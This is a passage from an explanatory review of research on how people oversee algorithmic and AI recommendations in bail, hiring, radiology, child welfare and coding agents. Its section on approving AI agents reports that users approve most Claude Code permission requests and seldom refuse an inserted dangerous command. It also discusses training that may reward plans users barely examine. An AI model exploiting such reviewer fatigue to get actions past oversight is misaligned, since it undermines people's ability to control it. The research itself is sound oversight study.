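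Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, assessed the quality of decisions in 1,891 first-arrest cases from the same trial. They counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime, and cash bail for someone who would not have committed one without it. Selective labels hide the second kind, because nobody sees how people on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

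Randomisation avoids this problem without extrapolation. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people. Because chance decided who went into which half, the number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both, though we don't know what it is. Say that 560 people in one half get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, and 580 in the other half do. The second half must then have about 20 fewer people on unnecessary cash bail, although we can't tell how many there are in either half.

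Showing the judge the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error, or to the total. It increased how often the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, but the judge still disagreed in more than a quarter of cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the PSA would have done alone. No part of the trial tested this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. They still concluded that the PSA would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The difference in missed crimes was not generally significant. When both errors are counted, the judge alone does better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. At lower ratios, including when the two are equally bad, the data don't show which does better. The data did not show the PSA to be better at any ratio between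 0.01 and 100.

The researchers also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, and it too was harsher than the judge. They present all these results as an illustration of their method, since they used interim data covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases.

### How both results can hold

An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge and still make worse decisions if it uses the wrong cutoff. Suppose that 25 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released on a signature bond. A judge requires cash bail from 20 defendants, including 6 of the 25. The algorithm requires it from 40, including 14 of the 25. If the algorithm required it from only the 20 defendants with the highest risk scores, they would include 8 of the 25.

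| | Judge | Algorithm, own cutoff | Algorithm, judge's bail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given cash bail | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | 14 | 26 | 12 |
| Missed crimes | 19 | 11 | 17 |
| Total errors | 33 | 37 | 29 |

The algorithm makes more errors than the judge when it uses its own cutoff, mostly because it is so harsh. When its cutoff is set to match the judge's bail rate, it makes fewer errors of both kinds. Ben-Michael and colleagues made the first comparison and Angelova and colleagues made the second, so they could have reached opposite conclusions even about the same court.

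The scores also differed. The mid-Atlantic city developed its score using data on its own defendants, and the score predicted misconduct nearly as well as a machine learning model did. In Dane County, Danser and colleagues found that people with high PSA scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones, so a judge loses little by ignoring such a score.

The studies also examined different decisions and outcomes. Angelova's team compared people who went free with people who stayed in jail, and counted both missed court dates and new arrests. The main results from Wisconsin compare cash bail, which some people pay and go home, with signature bonds, and count only new crime. Danser and colleagues estimate that the type of bail changes the behaviour of only about 5 percent of arrested people. If so, even perfect advice could not have reduced misconduct much.

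Ben-Michael and colleagues also treat the human side of the trial as a single decision-maker. If skill varies as much in Wisconsin as it did among the 62 judges, their result could depend heavily on who made the decisions.

Neither study supports a general conclusion about people and algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider research comparing judges with risk scores as mixed, with little evidence on when overrides help. The mid-Atlantic study is more informative about overrides because it isolates how well judges choose whom to release. The trial is better evidence on whether a court should adopt a risk score, and in Dane County the score had no measurable benefit.

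### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers face selective labels too, since they never see how a rejected applicant would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. They found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires.

The job was similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire on their skills, personality and likely responses to work situations, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Hoffman and colleagues report in the 2017 version of their working paper that 48 percent of applicants were green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

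The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because turnover is expensive in these jobs. The median worker whose job had ended lasted only 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. The test lengthened the average stay by about 25 percent, so it contained information that managers had lacked or had not been using.

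To study overrides, they looked at about 91,000 people whom 445 managers hired after the test arrived. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour. For example, if a manager with 10 green and 5 yellow applicants hired 3 greens and 1 yellow, the yellow hire went ahead of 7 greens, which makes 7 exceptions. Hiring 4 yellows would have made 40 exceptions, the most possible, so the exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5 percent. The average rate across all groups of applicants was 22 percent.

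A high exception rate could be a good or a bad sign. Managers might overrule the test often because they learn a lot from interviews, or because they like to hire people who share their hobbies. Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner, even when compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If they had made exceptions only because they knew something useful, their hires should have been better. This suggests that bias or misplaced confidence drove many of the exceptions. In the terms of the training example, the managers' different aims and mistakes often outweighed the value of their information.

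The researchers tested whether these managers were accepting less loyal workers to get more productive ones. Using data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people.

The study could make managers look worse than they were. The data include who started work but not who received an offer. If every green applicant at a location turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have overruled the test. Applicants in some pools might also have been weaker than their colours suggested, in which case a sensible manager would make more exceptions and still end up with worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues used several statistical controls to limit these problems, but only an experiment could eliminate them.

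The finding is also only a comparison of managers who overrule the test more often with colleagues who do so less, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake or that the firms would have done best to forbid them all. Selective labels make it hard to conclude more, because tenure is known only for the people the firms hired. Among them, greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. If managers hired yellows and reds only when they saw something special in them, the differences among all applicants would be larger, and the test would be a better guide than it appears from these hires.

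Among the bail judges, unlike among the hiring managers, the weaker ones did not override more often than the better ones. An employer or a court therefore can't assume that frequent overrides are a sign of poor judgement. It has to check how the overridden cases turned out.

### What doctors know that the software does not

Medicine offers more direct evidence, because researchers can give doctors private information or withhold it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions, and whether they saw contextual information about the case that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

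The radiologists' private information was therefore valuable, as the case for human review assumes, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own observations.

This second mistake leads to double counting. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that a shadow on a scan multiplies the odds by 4. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the odds at 4 to 9, or a probability of 31 percent. If the AI has flagged the patient only because of the same shadow, its prediction adds no information. A radiologist who treats the prediction as a second, equally strong piece of evidence will multiply by 4 again and get odds of 16 to 9, or 64 percent.

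Doctors' departures from medical guidelines raise the same question about expertise, with a written rule in place of an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies that suggest different answers. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that measurable differences in how much patients would benefit did not justify most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do. Doctors presumably want the best treatment for their own families, so a value gap is an unlikely explanation. They may know when a guideline doesn't fit, but they could also be overconfident, and adherence rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

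## How seeing a recommendation changes the reviewer's decision

The radiologists in the last experiment misjudged how much the AI's predictions told them. But a recommendation can also sway a reviewer who learns nothing from it. Suppose a judge receives a form recommending that a defendant be released. The recommendation may give the judge information, by suggesting that the defendant is safer than the judge thought. It also makes release less risky for the judge personally, because the judge can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. And a judge with forty hearings left that day may read the file less closely because there is already an answer on the form.

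Reviewers agree with the algorithm more often when they learn from its recommendations, use them to avoid blame, or stop reading the files. An agency therefore can't tell from the agreement rate which of these is happening.

### The cost of being wrong on your own

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who agrees with the designer on how bad each kind of mistake is, but who suffers an extra personal loss if a decision against the algorithm's recommendation turns out badly.

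In the table's example, the designer considers detaining a harmless person as bad as releasing someone who then offends. The judge incurs an extra loss of 2 for releasing an offender whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

| Mistake | Designer's loss | Judge's loss if the algorithm said "release" | Judge's loss if the algorithm said "detain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detaining someone harmless | 1 | 1 | 1 |
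| Releasing someone who offends | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the risk of an offence is *p*, detention has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. When the algorithm recommends release, releasing the defendant has an expected loss of *p*, so the judge releases anyone with a risk of up to 50 percent. When it recommends detention, release has an expected loss of 3*p*, and the cutoff drops to 25 percent. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention and the judge, taking that into account, puts the defendant's risk at 40 percent. The designer would want the defendant released, but the judge will detain them.

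One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples lets us calculate how much this matters. The judge and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the defendant offends if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the two kinds of mistake carry equal losses, the judge or the algorithm deciding alone would do best to detain people whose number is above 0.5, and would get 250 of every 1,000 cases wrong. A judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation and doesn't fear blame gets only 125 wrong. With the extra loss in the table, the judge accepts 87.5 percent of the recommendations to detain instead of 75 percent, and gets about 141 cases wrong. If the extra losses for going against either recommendation were overwhelming, the judge would accept every recommendation and get 250 wrong, the same as the algorithm alone.

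The judge in this example starts with the same values as the designer, and the recommendation itself creates the gap between their values. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none, and they suggest that algorithms should sometimes withhold recommendations.

The extra loss could come from an institution. A manager whose new hire performs badly can more easily explain the choice if a test rated the person highly. The loss could also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains and may judge both relative to the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the loss to be larger for risky decisions than for cautious ones. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued, and nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

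### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Courts often introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced the score first, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to separate the two effects. She found that a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

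Kentucky's risk score ran from 0 to 24 points. A court officer telephoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but never told the judge the number of points. From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

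The law recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90 percent of all defendants. Before the law, judges had released only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. Afterwards, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without it rose from a baseline of 31 percent, by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. Judges therefore still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

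To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between 13 and 14 points, who have nearly the same risk. After the law, those just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Some of this gap was due to the label, since judges heard "moderate" for defendants below the cutoff and "high" for those above it. Defendants just above the cutoff were also more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of nearly 40 percent over the 16 percent of defendants with 14 points who got lenient bail.

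The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the label for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The change of label there changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. With this correction, the recommendation's effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. The range of 30 to 40 percent reflects uncertainty about how strongly the label alone affects judges at the cutoff between moderate and high risk. It doesn't include statistical error, which is considerable because the pre-law data cover less than three months.

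The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though most of them already knew the risk levels, which suggests that it did more than inform them. Albright's explanation is that it protected judges from blame. A judge who releases someone without money bail looks careless if that person is rearrested, but after June 2011 the judge could say that the legislature had recommended it. The Virginia judges who thought that a low score gave them political cover described the same protection. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although judges could have learned almost nothing from the score in these cases.

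These results are good evidence that a recommendation matters apart from the prediction behind it, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Albright does not measure how much blame judges expected, and the direct support is anecdotal, such as New York judges announcing in court that the law had forced them to release someone. Kentucky's judges might have set less money bail because they thought they should respect what lawmakers wanted, not because they feared blame. Having to give a reason may also have discouraged some overrides, even if a few words were enough.

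### A score that recommends nothing

A field experiment in admissions at a highly selective American university found no detectable effect from changing the score that reviewers saw (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). The university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, estimating how likely the applicant was to be admitted based on its past decisions.

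Lee and colleagues built two models, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. The researchers could therefore test whether a more favourable score helped an applicant, without giving anyone a score from a model they knew to be worse.

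Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Larger disagreements between the models did not produce consistently larger effects. The university admitted applicants with high scores much more often than applicants with low ones, but the experiment suggests this was mostly because officers saw in the file the same strengths that raised the scores.

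The experiment rules out effects above about one percentage point, but with an admission rate of 4 percent, even a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight or used them but ignored modest differences.

The officers' score was also a different kind of advice from Kentucky's. The university presented it as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention. It came with no cutoff or recommended decision, so an officer who rejected an applicant with a 9 was not overriding anything. Others were also unlikely to blame the officer later, because a mistaken rejection is not visible. Together, the two studies are consistent with the idea that reviewers respond more to being told what to do than to a number. But admissions officers also had essays, recommendation letters and more time than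 a judge on the telephone, and any of these could explain the difference.

### Why reviewers stop checking

A reviewer with no fear of blame may still accept a wrong recommendation because checking it takes effort. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and always reveals an error, and an error that slips through takes an hour to fix. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 1 in 30 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer should check an algorithm that is right 90 percent of the time, but if it improves to 99 percent, the reviewer should accept its recommendations without checking. If the algorithm later gets worse, a reviewer who has stopped checking won't see the errors that would be a reason to start again.

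Automation bias goes further than this calculation, because it includes accepting a recommendation despite having evidence against it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software raised no alarm, like a pilot who misses a fault because the cockpit display didn't flag it. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, like a doctor who orders an unnecessary invasive test. Research they review links automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks, and finds less of it among people who have to answer for their decisions. The research also describes an opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are.

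An experiment with mammograms shows how common errors of commission, in which reviewers follow wrong recommendations, can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 percent correctly. Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, which would explain part of each gap, but experience clearly gave only partial protection against wrong ones.

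### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

In the training example, an adviser who accepts every recommendation does no worse than the algorithm, but this offers little protection if the algorithm malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a malfunction in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

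The researchers describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell in steps. It was correct on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

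Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 percent in the first block of ten to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI, which was 90 percent accurate. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI, so they must have caught some of its errors. But they still did worse in those blocks than participants did without its help. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so an accuracy of 58 percent means they accepted about 42 percent of them.

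Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Designers use this "decide first" procedure, a form of cognitive forcing, to keep people from relying on the software. The procedure did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who decided first got 52 percent right, about chance, while those who saw the recommendation first got 65 percent. With only 24 people in each group, this difference is weak evidence that the procedure does harm, and the trial could also have missed a small benefit.

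Lack of effort doesn't explain this result well. The participants who decided first had already listened to the recording and reached an answer before they switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones. Their first answers also stayed about equally accurate throughout.

This can be a reasonable thing to do for someone who believes the AI is 96 percent accurate. Suppose a doctor is right 75 percent of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

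(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 89 percent.

The doctor's mistake is to keep believing that the AI is 96 percent accurate. The doctor and the AI would disagree on 27 percent of the recordings if it were that accurate, and on 75 percent if it were always wrong. Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation should make this change easier to notice, because it reveals every disagreement. Yet only three people in each group mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 33 percent of those who had decided first said they had noticed it, compared with 42 percent of the others.

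As the AI got worse, participants lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led participants to question their own judgement.

A laboratory trial with headphones differs greatly from work in a clinic. Participants couldn't examine a patient or look up other results, and the AI always failed very quickly and in the same order. A real fault might be harder to notice, and a doctor in a hospital would be busier than the participants were.

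### Child welfare staff and a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues found a more encouraging result in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software used by the child welfare hotline malfunctioned. Staff were more likely to override the software when it showed them a wrongly computed score.

County staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20 that a model computed from the family's records. If the model predicted a very high chance that the authorities would have to remove a child from the home, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. A technical fault wrongly set some of the model's inputs to zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

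Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases the software labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were particularly good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Of the families they investigated, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Except at the top of the scale, staff were not much better at spotting scores that were too high.

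The reviewers gave the tool some weight. After its introduction, they investigated 71 percent of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 percent, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45 percent.

The recalculated score is still only the model's prediction, so these results show that staff could correct a faulty calculation but don't show that they could predict better than a working model. Some of the differences between the two scores also arose because the records had changed since the call. An investigation could lead the county to update a family's file, which could make the original score look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

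The hotline staff's most important advantage over the participants in the heart-sound trial was probably a second source of evidence. When the model wrongly recorded that a family had no history with the agency, the correct history was still in the county's database, and the caller might mention it too. A participant who doubted the AI about a heart murmur could only replay the same recording.

Experience may have mattered as well. The hotline staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, while 46 percent of the participants in the trial reported no professional experience. The county also didn't expect staff to always follow the score, because it measured only one of the things they had to consider. The doctors, by contrast, were answering the same yes-or-no question as an AI that was supposedly almost always right. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the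 score without an explanation may even have helped, since staff who saw a neat summary of its inputs might not have opened the original records.

Neither study varied these conditions, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. The results are also closer than they sound. The hotline staff still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label, and the doctors rejected more than half of the wrong recommendations in the last block. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people override more often when the software is wrong, and the answer may well be yes in both studies. Schlicker and colleagues also asked whether people do as well with a failing AI as they would without it, a much harder test.

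### Approving what AI agents do

A hotline worker makes one decision about each case. Someone who supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A coding agent, for example, asks for permission to run a command or change a file. Each request is a recommendation that the user reviews and then approves or refuses.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires: "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users want the task finished but are also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. After many harmless requests, they pay less attention to what they are approving. And because the agent does the work, they get less practice at the task and understand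 less of what they are reviewing.

Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the agents too. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour plans that are confident and easy to skim, which users will then examine even less. This risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate it in an agent that people use.

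The best figures on fatigue come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced the text of one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

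An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share of blocked commands by about half a percentage point. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

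Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them for a whole task, but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about what the user wants rather than about danger. Still, they show that people will read and push back when a question comes up rarely and they have an opinion about the answer.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a many-step plan while an agent carries it out. Claude Code's users have adapted, but mostly by avoiding review. In June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes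 switching them off as unsafe in most situations.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task, so it recommends asking for human decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. Between those points, the person monitors the agent, a role known as being "on the loop" rather than "in the loop."

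### Losing the skill to review

Mitchell and colleagues' phrase covers both fatigue and loss of skill, which need different remedies. A break or fewer requests may help a tired reviewer, but a reviewer who no longer knows how to do the task can miss an error even when fully alert.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry about skill to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice, yet the operator still has to take over in the rare, difficult cases it can't handle.

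There is still little evidence that people who review AI are losing their own skills. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts don't show that the programmers had forgotten how to program. Schlicker and colleagues point to a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, which raised the possibility that endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies, but it can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. The heart-sound trial was too short to detect a loss of skill, and participants' unaided accuracy held steady. But their confidence in their unaided answers fell within a single session, and people who trust themselves less may practise less.

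The Allegheny County staff who learned the job without the score will eventually leave. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after its introduction would catch the same errors, and suggest that they might need training in how to read the original records.

Doctors can keep a skill by practicing without the software, but this takes time that the software was supposed to save. In *Chest auscultation*, an essay on listening to the heart and lungs, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) propose that doctors compare what they hear with the AI's interpretation and use the differences to train their ears. This is close to the "decide first" procedure. Schlicker and colleagues also think the procedure may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, even though it did not help them catch the AI's mistakes.

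## Whether reviewers correct or add discrimination

Human reviewers can stop an algorithm from discriminating, as employers and public agencies often count on them to do, but they can also pass on its bias or add their own. In hiring experiments, reviewers adopted at least some of a biased AI's preferences. Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania investigated Black and white children at more similar rates than following their algorithm would have produced. In Kentucky, racial gaps in bail decisions grew after the state began giving judges the same recommendation for all defendants at the same risk level.

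### Recruiters and lenders in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave some reviewers a discriminatory AI and others an AI designed to be fair. They found that reviewers were equally likely to follow either one (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The experiment began with 528 members of the public playing the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate a job. They also received a loan of experimental money, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality,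 which lowered accuracy from more than 91 percent to 84.5 percent.

Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided without AI, a third saw the fair AI's recommendations and a third saw the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their hires got right, or how much one of their borrowers repaid.

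The researchers told participants with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not. The two groups still followed their AI about equally often, and neither followed it closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

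Even this weak influence changed who was successful. Participants who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans did not shrink. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

Before choosing, participants said which characteristics they cared about and which kind of applicant they preferred. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country. These stated preferences predicted participants' choices about equally well with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul's team had considered that a fair AI might help biased reviewers discriminate more precisely by giving them an accurate baseline to adjust. They found no sign of this, but the fair AI didn't weaken the effect of participants' preferences either.

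Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, adds that oversight "may even perpetuate it". The generic AI introduced discrimination against women compared with people deciding alone. But the experiment never let the AI decide alone, and the reviewers may well have discriminated less than it would have. Suppose an AI recommends the man in every pair of a man and a woman. If its recommendations took effect automatically, men would get every place. If reviewers followed 55 percent of them, women would get 45 percent of the places, so the reviewers would have removed most of the discrimination by ignoring much of the AI's advice.

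The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held small workshops with them. These participants saw themselves as representatives of their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. A group of 13 volunteers is not enough to show how common these attitudes are. But an applicant can't count on a reviewer who thinks this way to protect them from discrimination unless the employer wants that too.

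### Résumé screening with a biased AI

Participants followed a biased AI much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. The researchers recruited 528 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were white men, and two were men of another race, either Black, Asian or Hispanic depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and was included partly to hide the study's purpose and partly to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

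The first round had no AI. The other three rounds, in random order, had simulated recommendations with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real language models preferred white candidates, and also tested the same bias in reverse. With severe bias, the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates.

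| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
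| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When the bias was severe, they resisted it, but only slightly. Some of the smaller shifts, such as the fall from 41 to 23 percent in low-status jobs, were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

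Taking an implicit association test before screening seemed to reduce the bias. This test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, here between race and status. Participants who took it first were about 13 percent more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and less likely by a similar amount to choose Asian candidates for low-status ones. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of these individual comparisons was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so if the test helped, it may have done so by reminding them of stereotypes.

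A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 percentage points when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. This fits lead author Kyra Wilson's comment in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025): "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

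The Washington participants were not recruiters, and they had little reason to reject the AI's recommendations because the candidates were equally qualified. When two people seem equally good, a recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between them, and the employer loses nothing by following it. The European participants had seen a summary of their own preferences and a description of the AI's, and their applicants differed in education, income and interview score. The Washington result is therefore strongest as evidence about close calls. But close calls are common in hiring, and a recruiter who sees two white men recommended for one job can't tell from that list whether the AI is biased or those two happened to be better.

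### Harsh marks that teachers let stand

Reviewers may also be more willing to accept an AI's mistake when it makes the result too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) describe an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh for some exercises, which had four right answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for others, which had one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI, chosen at random, and asked what mark the teacher would give.

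Their main measure, the "grading fairness gap", sounds like a difference between groups of students, but it is the distance between a teacher's mark and the mark the work deserved:

gap = | teacher's mark − fair mark |

A teacher who gives 6 to work that deserves 8 has a gap of 2, and so does one who gives 10. A gap of zero means the teacher fully corrected the error.

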